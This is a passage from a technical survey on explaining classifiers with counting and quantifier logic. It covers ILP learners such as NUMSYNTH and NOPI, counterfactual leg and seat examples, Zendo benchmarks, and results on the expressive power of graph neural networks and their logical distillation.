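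However, the formula this algorithm returns never contains a counting term. On one fixed structure, plain first-order formulas can pick out the same objects as counting formulas, and the algorithm uses this fact. Its output amounts to "the surroundings of *x* look exactly like those of the first positive example, or those of the second, or …". For spiders, that would be a list of the leg arrangements in the accepted pictures. The list fits the examples perfectly but doesn't contain the number eight. A proof that counting concepts are learnable therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned formula works as an explanation.

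*Complexity of Clique-Guarded First-Order Logic with Counting* (Lange and Schweikardt, 2026) gives a newer algorithm that does return counting formulas. It works in the agnostic setting, where there may be no formula that fits all the labels and the aim is an error rate close to the lowest possible. This suits surrogates well, because when the labels are a classifier's outputs, a formula's error rate is one minus its fidelity. The algorithm can also list every hypothesis up to a size limit, most accurate first. If the examples don't separate "at least eight" from "exactly eight", a user would see both near the top of the list instead of only one, chosen arbitrarily.

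Lange and Schweikardt had to restrict the logic to achieve this. A formula may compare the counts of two objects only if some relation connects them directly. This allows "two touching animals have the same number of legs" but not "two animals on the same leaf have the same number of legs", where only the leaf connects the animals. Allowing the second kind of comparison makes even checking a formula intractable on structures as simple as coloured trees of height two. It also removes the bound on the formulas' VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a formula can label in every possible way as its parameters vary. A class of yes-or-no concepts is learnable from random examples only if this number is finite.

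### Which legs the sentence counts

These formulas count the legs in a structure, but "it has eight legs" could refer to the legs visible in the picture, the legs the animal has, or the number normal for its kind. The three numbers agree for an intact spider in full view but differ when a leg is hidden or missing.

| Picture | Visible legs | Legs of this animal | Legs typical of the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
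| Spider in full view | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Spider with one leg behind a twig | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Spider that has lost a leg | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Ant drawn with eight legs | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Two of the pictures show seven legs. As with the legs under a leaf, a classifier that accepts these pictures as spiders must be using a looser rule than "eight visible legs", or something else. For the spider that has lost a leg, "it has eight legs" is also false of the animal itself and true only of spiders in general.

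Suppose the contrast class is ants, as in "a spider rather than an ant". Twigs and leaves can hide legs but can't add any, so an animal with seven visible legs has too many to be a normal ant. A sensible classifier might therefore use a threshold of seven visible legs. The faithful explanation would then be "because it has more than six legs", even though "because it has eight legs" sounds more natural and fits every spider in full view.

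The drawn ant tests the reverse case. A classifier that relies only on the number of legs has to output "spider", while one that relies on body shape may still output "ant". The two classifiers could agree on every ordinary photograph.

With two animals in a picture, the formula also has to specify whose legs it counts:

```
#(y).Leg(y) = 8                                        eight legs in the picture
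∃x ( Animal(x) ∧ #(y).( Leg(y) ∧ PartOf(y,x) ) = 8 )   an animal with eight legs
```

If a spider sits next to an ant, 14 legs are in view, so the first formula is false and the second is true. If two ants sit side by side and each has two legs hidden, eight legs are in view, and the first formula is true and the second is false.

### Where a learner gets its numbers

The simplest way to get a count is to supply a predicate for it, as Murali and Madhusudan did with the count relation they gave their solver. That relation records totals for the whole picture, so it would give 14 legs for the spider and the ant together. Their search also lets variables range only over objects, not numbers. This rules out the natural way to write "as many cats as dogs", which uses a variable for the number that the two counts share.

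A more flexible option is to supply Legs(x,n), meaning that *x* has *n* legs, and let the learner find the threshold. Traditional ILP systems have trouble finding it. *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (Upreti and Belle, 2025) traces the problem to the bottom clause, which systems like Aleph build from a single positive example. If that example is a spider with eight legs, the only leg count in the clause is eight. The learner can propose "has eight legs", but it would have to compare several examples to find a threshold of seven.

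NUMSYNTH, which Hocquette and Cropper (2023) presented in *Relational Program Synthesis with Numerical Reasoning*, extends Popper to do this. It first generates a rule with a gap where the number should be:

```
Spider(x) ← Legs(x,n) ∧ n ≥ N
```

It then collects the value of *n* for every example and passes the resulting conditions on *N* to a solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying all of them at once. If the classifier accepts pictures with eight legs and rejects pictures with six, the conditions are

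```
8 ≥ N  ∧  ¬( 6 ≥ N )
```

Both 7 and 8 satisfy them, and NUMSYNTH may return either. In Hocquette and Cropper's own example, lists with zero or two elements are positive and lists with five or six are negative, so any maximum length of at least two and less than five fits the examples. They say this freedom is why NUMSYNTH's accuracy stays below 100%.

In the experiments, NUMSYNTH's main advantage over Aleph was on rules with more than one number. One task used Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule about structures made of pieces. The rule was that two pieces touch and one has a size of at least seven. Aleph reached 98% accuracy and NUMSYNTH 99%, although Aleph relied on handwritten definitions to find thresholds. On a task that required learning an interval, Aleph reached 69% and NUMSYNTH 99%. Aleph works out each number separately, so it struggles to find both a lower and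 an upper limit for the same quantity, as in "between seven and nine legs".

NUMSYNTH can't tolerate noise, which is a serious drawback when the counts come from a detector. If a detector finds each leg 95% of the time, independently of the others, it records about 28% of eight-legged animals as having seven legs. A classifier whose rule is "at least eight legs" accepts those pictures and rejects pictures of animals that really have seven. The solver then has to satisfy both 7 ≥ N and ¬(7 ≥ N), which no number does.

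Upreti and Belle's combination of the ILP system PyGol with the solver Z3 is more lenient, but only towards negative examples. The rule has to cover every positive example, while covering a negative one lowers the rule's score. A single accepted spider with one leg missed in the count would therefore lower the threshold to seven. On the interval task, this system reached 91% accuracy, while NUMSYNTH reached 100%. On a harder task that combined several numerical conditions, Upreti and Belle's system reached 78%, and NUMSYNTH ran out of time.

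A learner has to compare two counts with each other to express "more occupied seats than empty ones". Hocquette and Cropper say that NUMSYNTH supports conditions that limit the difference between two variables, and "the difference is at least one" would be enough here. But Upreti and Belle report that NUMSYNTH's current implementation is designed for comparisons with constants, and they present their own system as a way to compare variables.

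### Adding and removing a leg

Better solvers can't make up for missing examples. If the only pictures are of intact beetles and spiders, there is no way to tell a threshold of seven legs from one of eight, or whether there is an upper limit. The useful examples are counterfactual images made by adding or removing one leg in a picture that the classifier accepts. The table shows what seven candidate rules predict for such images.

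| Rule for "spider" | 7 legs | 8 legs | 9 legs | 6 legs | 10 legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least eight | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exactly eight | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| An even number | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| At most eight | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| At least seven | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seven to nine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Any number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

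All seven rules accept the original picture, which has eight legs. When one leg is removed, three rules reject the picture and four accept it. Adding a leg to the original separates "at least eight" from "exactly eight", which no deletion can do. The images with seven, eight and nine legs are enough to distinguish "at least eight" and "at most eight" from all the other candidates. Identifying the other five rules also requires the images with six and ten legs. Across all five images, no two rules give the same results.

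No finite set of images can exclude every other possible rule, since a classifier might accept images with exactly eight legs and also images with more than a hundred. But if the rule is a simple threshold, one rejected image with seven legs and one accepted image with eight are enough to determine it. Thresholds are a reasonable first thing to try when the explanation is for people, because almost all simple English quantifier words are monotone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This means that adding objects with the property can only make the statement true, as with "some", or can only make it false, as with "no".

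Adding or removing a leg also changes the total area covered by legs, so a classifier that measures this area could reject seven legs and accept nine, just like one that follows "at least eight". Testing one drawing with seven thick legs and another with eight thin legs of the same total area would distinguish these classifiers. A classifier may also reject a spider with nine legs because it looks unusual rather than because of an upper limit, so it helps to add the extra leg in several places and to add something else of the same size as a comparison.

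Removing a spider's leg shows whether the classifier needs the eighth leg to output "spider". To test whether eight legs are enough, one can add two legs to an ant. If the output is still "ant", the number of legs is at most part of the reason for outputting "spider", and a rule that mentions only the count is incomplete.

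## Explanations that say "all" or "none"

"Full because all seats are occupied" contains no number. It can be true of a minibus or a double-decker, and on either of them one empty seat makes it false. As a formula about a bus *x*, it is

```
∀y ( (Seat(y) ∧ PartOf(y,x)) → Occupied(y) )
```

An equivalent formula uses "there is" and two negations:

```
¬∃y ( Seat(y) ∧ PartOf(y,x) ∧ ¬Occupied(y) )
```

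In words, there is no seat on the bus that is not occupied. This is the form in which a learning program can find the rule, though people rarely put it that way.

### Which seats are "all seats"

The formula restricts the claim to the seats of one bus, but we still have to decide what Seat covers. If it includes the driver's seat, a parked bus with a passenger in every other seat is not full until the driver returns. Photographs of buses in traffic can't show whether a classifier includes that seat, because the driver is always in it. Many seats aren't visible in a photograph taken from the pavement, so Seat has to mean "visible seat", just as Leg had to mean "visible leg".

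If a bus has no seats, as on some airport shuttles, the formula is vacuously true, because there is no seat to violate it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard logic requires the domain to contain at least one object, so "everything is P" always implies "something is P". That requirement doesn't prevent vacuous truth here, because the domain contains the bus even when there are no seats.

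The formula also depends on a complete description of the picture. To conclude that no seat is empty, a program has to assume that it has found every seat and every passenger. This is the closed-world assumption, which is built into negation as failure. If a detector finds each passenger 99% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all 40 passengers on a full bus only 67% of the time, so about a third of full buses appear to have an empty seat. Missing an empty seat can make a bus appear full when it isn't. In a dark photograph where the detector finds no seats, "all seats are occupied" is vacuously true.

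### One full bus, four explanations

On a bus with 40 seats and a passenger in each, several explanations are true. The table compares four of them on other buses. "Occupied" means a person is sitting on the seat, and "free" means nothing is on it.

| Bus | All seats are occupied | All 40 seats are occupied | No seat is free | There are 40 passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seats, 40 people seated | True | True | True | True |
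| 30 seats, 30 people seated | True | False | True | False |
| 50 seats, 40 people seated | False | False | False | True |
| 40 seats, 39 people seated, a suitcase on the last seat | False | False | True | False |
| No seats, 40 people standing | True | False | True | True |

"No seat is free" is equivalent to "all seats are occupied" only if every seat without a person counts as free. A classifier that checks for bare upholstery would accept the bus with the suitcase, but one that checks for a person on each seat would reject it. If every bus in a dataset has 40 seats and no luggage or standing passengers, all four explanations have the same fidelity.

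### Why ordinary rules can't express "all"

Most ILP systems learn rules in which a variable that occurs only on the right side means "there is". An example is a rule for scenes with a red cone:

```
HasRedCone(x) ← Cone(y) ∧ PartOf(y,x) ∧ Red(y)
```

A rule holds for every value of all its variables, including *y*, but one red cone is enough for *x* to qualify. Because *y* doesn't occur in the conclusion, "for every *y*, if *y* is a red cone in *x*, then *x* qualifies" is equivalent to "if there is a red cone in *x*, then *x* qualifies".

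No collection of such rules can define "full". If the rules accept a full bus, they do so because certain objects are present and have certain properties. Adding an empty seat doesn't change those objects or their properties, so the rules still accept the bus, though it is no longer full. Allowing conditions such as "*y* is not occupied" makes no difference, because the new seat doesn't change whether the old ones are occupied.

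The argument assumes that adding a seat leaves the existing facts unchanged. If the background knowledge numbers the seats and marks the last one, a recursive rule (one that refers to itself) can check them in order until it reaches the end. Popper can learn such rules. In *Generalisation Through Negation and Predicate Invention* (Cerna and Cropper, 2024), it recognised sorted lists with 98% accuracy, and a list is sorted only if every pair of neighbours is in order. But seats in a photograph aren't ordered unless someone supplies an order. A user could also supply "has an empty seat" as a predicate and let the learner negate it, but then the user has already provided most of the explanation.

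### Inventing "has an empty seat"

Cerna and Cropper's system, NOPI, finds the missing predicate itself. For buses, the result would look like this:

```
Full(x) ← Bus(x) ∧ not Inv(x)
Inv(x)  ← Seat(y) ∧ PartOf(y,x) ∧ not Occupied(y)
```

"Not" is negation as failure, and Inv is an invented predicate, meaning one that wasn't in the input. The lower rule makes Inv true of any bus with an unoccupied seat, and the upper rule accepts the buses for which Inv fails. The definition needs both the negation and the invented predicate. If "not Occupied(y)" were directly in the rule for Full, the rule would accept any bus with an unoccupied seat. The "not" has to apply to the whole statement "there is an unoccupied seat", and Inv expresses that statement as a single predicate that the upper rule can negate.

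Cerna and Cropper explain the advantage with the guessing game Zendo. Their first examples fit the rule "there are two red cones". Two further examples contradict it, so Cerna and Cropper change it to "exactly two red cones or exactly three". This rule needs another alternative for four red cones, and for each larger number. "All the cones are red" covers every case, and the two rules above express it if seats are replaced with cones and "occupied" with "red".

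The repaired rule still needs "all". One of the later negative examples has three red cones and a green one, so it contains exactly three red cones. To exclude it, the rule has to mean "three cones, all of them red".

### How NOPI searches

NOPI extends Popper, which infers from a missed positive example that versions with extra conditions will miss it too. That inference can fail when a rule negates an invented predicate. Suppose the first attempt at the red-cone rule is

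```
Good(x) ← Scene(x) ∧ not Inv(x)
Inv(x)  ← Cone(y) ∧ PartOf(y,x)
```

This means "there are no cones", and it fails because every positive scene contains a cone. Adding the condition "not Red(y)" to the lower rule makes Inv true of fewer scenes, so Good becomes true of more. The new version is the correct answer, but a program following Popper's inference would have discarded it. *Learning Higher-Order Logic Programs From Failures* (Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk, 2021) had extended Popper with templates that take other predicates as inputs, and kept Popper's inferences valid by excluding most uses of negation.

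NOPI instead tracks negations by assigning a polarity to each predicate that its rules define. The polarity is positive if an even number of negations lie between the predicate and the target, and negative if the number is odd. Here Good is positive and Inv is negative. For a negative predicate, the effects are reversed, so extra conditions make the whole program accept more and extra alternative rules make it accept less. After "no cones" fails, NOPI therefore discards versions with a second rule for Inv but keeps the version with "not Red(y)".

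This works only if no predicate has both polarities. Cerna and Cropper call programs that meet this requirement polar. The requirement is not very restrictive, because a predicate that needs both polarities can usually appear twice under different names. Cerna and Cropper prove that every program in which no predicate depends on its own negation has a polar equivalent.

Tracking polarity helped more on some tasks than others. With Popper's original inferences, NOPI still solved "all red", but its accuracy on "exactly one piece is blue" fell from 100% to 55%. Discarding only the failed hypothesis each time is safe but slow, taking 49 seconds on that task compared with 11 seconds for polar pruning.

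### The Zendo results

The Zendo tasks are modelled on a psychology experiment from 2018. According to *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), 30 people each tried to work out ten rules. For each rule, they started from one example and asked about seven more scenes. Cerna and Cropper gave the learning programs labelled scenes and chose six rules for which negation and predicate invention should help. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

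| Secret rule | NOPI | Aleph | Popper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is upright | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| All pieces are red | 100 | 67 | 55 |
| All pieces are the same size | 100 | 65 | 0 |
| Exactly one piece is blue | 100 | 58 | 55 |
| All pieces are blue or small | 100 | 21 | 0 |
| The largest piece is red | 100 | 45 | 0 |

NOPI, Popper and Aleph could all negate colours and other supplied predicates, but only NOPI could negate an invented one. The comparison with Popper is more informative than the one with Aleph, because NOPI and Popper received identical input and differed only in this ability. Aleph ran with its default settings, and Cerna and Cropper call that comparison "indicative only".

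The rules are more informative than the percentages. For "all red", NOPI returned the intended two rules. Popper returned four, one of which accepts any scene containing an upright piece whose size equals its first coordinate. Aleph listed five training scenes by number and added six rules for the others. Popper's and Aleph's rules would be worse than no explanation, because they name conditions unrelated to the true rule.

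"Exactly one piece is blue" is on the list because "exactly" contains a hidden "all". In the notation used here, NOPI's solution is

```
Good(x)  ← PartOf(y,x) ∧ Blue(y) ∧ not Inv(x,y)
Inv(x,y) ← PartOf(z,x) ∧ Blue(z) ∧ z≠y
```

"Exactly one blue piece" means that there is a blue piece *y*, and every blue piece is *y*. "Exactly eight legs" has the same form. An ordinary rule with enough variables can express "at least eight", but it can't express "exactly eight" unless someone supplies the count.

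NOPI often does worse than Popper when a task doesn't need this extra ability. On four other Zendo tasks without "all", it scored 0% and used up its 300 seconds, while Popper scored between 98% and 100%. Across 37 tasks of this kind, NOPI scored 0% on 23 and Popper on five. Cerna and Cropper attribute this to NOPI having far more candidate rules to search. They leave it to future work to detect automatically when a problem needs negation and invention.

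That is awkward for anyone explaining a classifier, because they are trying to find out whether it follows an "all" rule. Running both systems and comparing their fidelity on new pictures would be a reasonable compromise. NOPI also accepts only hypotheses that fit every example. If a third of full buses appear to have an empty seat, the correct rule fails, and NOPI would have to find a more complicated one or return nothing.

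### The buses a learner needs to see

A learner can distinguish "all" from a count only if the examples vary in the size of the domain. If a classifier accepts full buses with 20, 30 and 50 seats, its rule can't be "there are 40 passengers". It might still be "there are at least 20 passengers", so the learner also needs examples of buses with empty seats.

The buses with empty seats should have only one each. If half the seats are empty, "all seats are occupied" and "at least 95% of seats are occupied" are both false. If one seat out of 40 is empty, 97.5% are occupied, so only the second rule is true. If one out of ten is empty, both are false again, so the bus needs at least 20 seats. The position of the empty seat should also vary between buses, because a classifier may use only the front rows.

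Removing the empty seat is another informative change. A bus with 39 passengers and 40 seats isn't full, but it becomes full when the empty seat is removed. A classifier that follows "all seats are occupied" should therefore change its answer, while one that counts passengers should not.

*Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Heap Predicates* (2025) makes this point more generally. Positive examples only have to satisfy the rule, but negative examples have to cover every way a rule can be wrong. Without the right negative examples, a learner may define a balanced tree by limiting how much taller the left side can be, but not the right. The paper's method avoids negative examples by looking for the most specific rule that fits the positive ones. If it were given only full buses with 40 seats, it would presumably include the number 40 in the rule, so the positive examples would still have to vary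 in size.

Few image benchmarks provide this variation. In a task from *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), each part of a picture always contains three objects, so "all the same colour" can't be distinguished from "three of the same colour". Gao and colleagues tested their rule learner on three picture patterns, each of which only requires that certain objects exist.

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) does better. It presents Zendo as computer-generated images of one to seven pieces, and players propose new scenes to test their guesses. Its rule language has "exclusively" and "zero" as built-in predicates, so a program that uses the language doesn't have to invent them. Such a program, combined with a vision model trained on these scenes, won 92.1% of games. The best agents based on general vision-language models won 35.7%, though the GPT models among them were set to low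 reasoning effort. People won 73.3% but played only six of the 28 games.

A player wins only by stating a rule logically equivalent to the secret one, which is a much stricter test than fidelity. One agent labelled 80.7% of scenes correctly but won just 15.7% of its games. The agents also chose scenes poorly. On average, a random scene was expected to provide 0.392 bits of information about the rule, while scenes proposed by the vision-language agents provided at most 0.245. For a rule with "all", random scenes at least vary the number of pieces.

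### Explaining a decision by what is absent

A heatmap can't show that no seat on a bus is free, because a full bus has no free seat to highlight. Rabold and colleagues made this objection to heatmaps with the example of a classifier that decides a person is not a terrorist because the person is holding a flower, not a weapon. A rule with "not" can express that the weapon is missing.

An earlier proposal, *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018), gives explanations of the form "class *y* because these features are present and those are absent". It borrows the term "pertinent negative" from medicine, where the absence of a symptom can be part of a diagnosis. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) object that the 2018 experiments on images used only digits and treated black pixels as absence, whereas black pixels in a photograph may be part of an object.

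Hesse and colleagues say that a unit in a network encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures with a green pixel from pictures without one. The output for "no green pixel" received positive input from red and blue pixels and negative input from green ones. An ordinary attribution for a picture without green therefore highlighted the red and blue pixels, which did not help explain the output. When they computed the attribution for the same output on a picture with a green pixel, that pixel received a negative score.

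This makes the missing concept visible, but it doesn't establish that the network follows a rule with "none". The pictures always had between 8 and 12 pixels of other colours. Judging by the weights that Hesse and colleagues describe, the network weighs green pixels against the others, so enough red pixels should outweigh a single green one, and the network would classify a large picture with one green pixel as having none. A bus classifier could work the same way, with each passenger counting for "full" and each empty seat against it. It might reject every small bus with an empty seat but accept a large bus with one. Varying the number of pixels or seats would reveal both errors.

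Units that respond to absence also occur in large image classifiers. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in a late layer of the network VGG19 and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. The average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen for activating the unit least. In another network, ResNet-50, some units responded to features of one dog breed and were suppressed by features of a similar breed. "It has no Leonberger features" may therefore be part of the reason for the label "Border Collie", although these experiments measured single units and not the final decision.

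In a test with images of skin lesions, a network's decision itself depended on the absence of a feature. Hesse and colleagues added a colourful patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They then trained the network with a penalty for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. Its average accuracy of 77% on new images without this bias suggested that the penalty had worked, but the network still treated the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer. When they put patches on the malignant images instead, it recognised only 17% of them. A second penalty, against using the patch as evidence that a lesion was not malignant, raised this figure to 43%.

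## Counting rules extracted from graph neural networks

A program has to find the legs or seats in a photograph before it can count them. A graph comes with its objects and relations already listed, so if a rule about it is wrong, poor detection of the parts can't be the reason. A graph consists of nodes, which can have labels, and edges, which connect pairs of nodes. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are the nodes and the chemical bonds are the edges. A graph is therefore a structure in the logical sense. The nodes are the domain, each label is a predicate such as Red(x), and E(x,y) means that an edge connects *x* and *y*.

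The usual classifier for graph inputs is a graph neural network, which assigns a class to a single node or a whole graph. Because the input already specifies the parts, researchers have been able to prove which counting formulas these networks can compute.

### How a network counts neighbours

Every node starts with a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its labels. Each layer of the network then updates all the vectors by message passing:

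1. Each node collects the current vectors of its neighbours.
2. An aggregation function, such as the sum, mean or maximum, turns them into one vector.
3. A combination function, usually a small neural network, computes the node's new vector from this result and the node's old vector.

After two layers, a node's vector can depend on nodes up to two steps away. Some networks also have a global readout, which gives every node an aggregate over all nodes in the graph, connected or not.

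Here is a graph with five nodes:

```
Nodes:  a, b, c, d, e
Red:    b, c, d
Edges:  a–b, a–c, a–d, a–e, b–c
```

If red nodes start with the number 1 and the others with 0, adding up the numbers on a node's neighbours gives *s*, its number of red neighbours. The combination function min(1, max(0, s − 2)) outputs 1 if the node has at least three red neighbours and 0 otherwise.

| Node | Sum | Mean | Maximum | "At least three red neighbours" |
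|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) shows that the sum of the neighbours' vectors preserves how often each vector occurs, the mean preserves only proportions, and the maximum ignores repetition. For example, the mean is the same for three red neighbours out of four as for six out of eight, and the maximum is the same for one red neighbour as for three.

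### Graded modal logic and C2

In logic, the test in the table is ∃≥3 y (E(x,y) ∧ Red(y)). It belongs to graded modal logic, which builds formulas from labels, "and", "or", "not", and the phrase "at least *k* neighbours satisfy φ", where φ is another formula of the same kind. C2 is first-order logic with counting quantifiers but only two variables, which a formula may use repeatedly:

```
∃≥2 y ( E(x,y) ∧ ∃=1 x ( E(y,x) ∧ Red(x) ) )
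```

This means that *x* has at least two neighbours that each have exactly one red neighbour. It is true of *a* because *b* and *c* are such neighbours. The inner quantifier reuses the letter *x* for a different node, so the formula doesn't need a third variable. Graded modal logic can express this too, but unlike C2, it can't express "at least three red nodes are not neighbours of *x*".

Neither logic can express that *x* is part of a triangle. Every node in a hexagon or in a pair of separate triangles has two neighbours, so if all nodes have the same label, message passing gives them all the same vector after every layer. A global readout doesn't distinguish the two graphs either, because both have six nodes. A rule that mentions a triangle may have high fidelity on a sample, but it can't be equivalent to a network of this type.

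*Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C²* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2026) summarises the main link between these logics and networks, a 2020 result by Barceló and colleagues. Networks without a readout can compute exactly those first-order properties of nodes that graded modal logic can express. Networks with a readout can compute every property that C² can express, but Barceló and colleagues left open whether these networks could compute any other first-order properties.

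Hauke and Wałęga prove that graph neural networks can recognise some first-order properties that no C2 formula expresses. Their example is a graph with directed edges that put all the nodes in a strict order, like a queue with an arrow from each person to everyone further back. The usual first-order definition needs three variables to say that if *x* is ahead of *y* and *y* is ahead of *z*, then *x* is ahead of *z*, and no C2 formula is equivalent to it. A network can recognise such an order by counting. For a queue of four, the first layer gives each node the number 10ⁿ, where *n* is its number of incoming edges, so the nodes get 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The second layer adds up these numbers over each node's incoming edges, giving 0, 1, 11 and 111. The readout then checks that all the first-layer numbers differ and that each node's sum consists of *n* ones.

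Those functions are unusual, but Funk and Kojelis proved in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (2026) that ordinary sums are enough. A graph with four nodes is a strict order exactly when it has six edges and four paths of two steps, and a network can count both. They also showed that this extra power disappears when the number of neighbours per node is limited, as in molecules. Networks with a readout can then compute exactly the first-order properties that can be expressed in graded modal logic with one addition, "at least *k* nodes in the whole graph satisfy φ".

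*The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga, 2026) limits the counting instead. In its bounded networks, an aggregation function treats any vector that occurs more than *k* times as if it occurred *k* times. A node can then have only finitely many different vectors, and each network is equivalent to a formula. The table combines these results.

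| What the network aggregates | What networks of this type can express |
|---|---|
| Neighbours, ignoring repetition | Exactly modal logic ("some neighbour", "every neighbour") |
| Neighbours, with capped counts | Exactly graded modal logic |
| Neighbours and all nodes, with capped counts | Exactly graded modal logic with "at least *k* nodes in the graph" |
| Neighbours and non-neighbours separately, with capped counts | Exactly C2 |
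| Neighbours, without a cap | Graded modal logic, plus properties outside first-order logic |
| Neighbours and all nodes, without a cap | C2, further first-order properties, and properties outside first-order logic |

The third type can't test whether a node has exactly three non-neighbours. Without a cap on counts, a network can calculate the number of non-neighbours by subtracting the node's number of neighbours from the total number of nodes. With a cap, this fails once both counts have reached it.

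### Networks without an equivalent rule

Sums and means, which are standard in practice, have no cap. If a network adds 1 for each red neighbour and subtracts 1 for each blue one, it can test whether a node has more red neighbours than blue. No first-order formula expresses this for graphs of every size. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) gives a network based on means that tests whether at least half of a node's neighbours have a certain label, which first-order logic can't define either. Any first-order rule for either network will be wrong on some graph, however well it matches the network on a sample.

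A richer explanation language can solve this. *On Counting Graphs for Modal Logic with Counting* (Ghosh, 2026) uses a logic called K#, whose formulas can compare counts, as in "at least two more red neighbours than blue". K# is exactly as expressive as the networks that use sums and min(1, max(0, s)), the function from the five-node example. Every such network therefore has an equivalent K# formula, but the formula may be too long to read.

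### Logical distillation step by step

Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, extract counting rules from trained networks. Distillation means training a simpler model with the help of a more complex one. Their simpler model is an iterated decision tree, a sequence of decision trees with one for each layer of the network and one for its final output. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf. Here the questions ask whether more than *n* nodes in some group, such as a node's neighbours, have a certain feature. The method works as follows:

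1. Make a table with one row for every node in every training graph. The columns contain counts, such as the node's number of red neighbours.
2. Train a tree, at most two questions deep, to predict from these counts the vector that the network gives each node after its first layer.
3. Group leaves with similar predicted vectors. Each group becomes a new yes-or-no feature of nodes.
4. Add these features to the table and repeat the process for the next layer.
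5. Train the last tree to predict the network's class for the whole graph from counts over all its nodes.

Besides the network's answers, this method uses its intermediate vectors, which show which nodes the network treats alike.

Replacing each new feature with its definition gives a formula. In the five-node graph, suppose the first tree tests whether a node has more than zero red neighbours, then whether it has more than one. Its leaves are "none" (*d* and *e*), "exactly one" (*b* and *c*) and "two or more" (*a*). If the second tree tests whether a node has more than one neighbour in the "exactly one" leaf, this gives the C2 formula above with the reused *x*.

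Pluska and colleagues prove that iterated decision trees can express every C2 formula about a node if their questions can also cover non-neighbours. They then add questions about proportions, such as "more than half of the neighbours", which first-order logic cannot express. The extended trees still cannot express "more red neighbours than blue".

### Accuracy, fidelity and size

Three of the datasets contain real molecules. AIDS has 2,000 compounds labelled by their activity against HIV, BZR has 405 labelled by how strongly they bind to a receptor, and PROTEINS has 1,113 proteins labelled as enzymes or not. In the artificial dataset BAMultiShapes, the class depends on whether a random graph has exactly two of three attached shapes. Pluska and colleagues also generated 1,000 random graphs with 13 nodes and labelled them with three rules:

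- Majority: more than half of the nodes have a certain label.
- Degree: some node has fewer than four or more than nine neighbours.
- Nested: for at least half of the nodes, at least half of their neighbours have more than six neighbours.

The table gives average test results for one of the two types of network, a graph convolutional network. The last column is for an iterated decision tree that learned only from the correct labels, without using the network.

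| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Distilled rule's accuracy | Distilled rule's fidelity | Fidelity of a tree trained without the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| BZR | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| PROTEINS | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| BAMultiShapes | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Degree | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
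| Nested | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Only the degree rule is in C2, and for that rule the distilled version was five percentage points more accurate than the network. Pluska and colleagues say they recovered the majority and degree rules exactly, but average accuracy for the degree rule was 0.93, so they can't have recovered it exactly in every run. All these graphs have 13 nodes, so "more than half" and "at least seven" give the same labels on the majority dataset.

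The rules vary widely in size. For AIDS, one of the extracted rules only checks whether the graph has more than 12 nodes. For BAMultiShapes, one rule assigns a graph to the class with two shapes if more than 31.2% of its nodes have between three and eleven neighbours and at least 15 nodes have at most one neighbour. This rule had perfect test accuracy, but none of the shapes that define the class appear in it. For BZR and PROTEINS, the result often contained more than ten trees, and Pluska and colleagues left interpreting it to future work.

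### When the rule is more accurate than the network

Pluska and colleagues say that they want a better classifier, and that they use the network as a guide for learning an interpretable model of the data. Higher accuracy is welcome for that purpose, but an explanation of the network also has to reproduce the network's mistakes.

The table makes it possible to estimate how many mistakes the rule reproduces. With two classes, the rule and the network disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong, so

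```
share that both get wrong =
    ( network's error + rule's error − disagreement ) / 2
```

On the degree dataset, the network and the distilled rule are both wrong on a fraction (0.12 + 0.07 − 0.08)/2 = 0.055 of the examples, so the rule reproduces a little under half of the network's mistakes. The tree trained without the network had an accuracy of 0.96 and reproduces almost none of them, since the same calculation gives (0.12 + 0.04 − 0.15)/2 = 0.005. The distilled rule therefore contains information about this particular network.

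For AIDS, the result is (0.08 + 0.01 − 0.08)/2 = 0.005, so the distilled rule reproduces almost none of the network's mistakes, and its fidelity is no higher than that of the tree trained without the network. The rule "more than 12 nodes" seems to describe the dataset rather than how the network classifies molecules. Pluska and colleagues even say that, to their knowledge, no existing graph network had found this rule. When the network misclassifies a molecule, the rule usually supports the opposite decision.

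One could use the rule and discard the network. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) takes this approach with a classifier made entirely of logical rules, including rules about how often a pattern occurs in a graph.

### Rules that hold on every input

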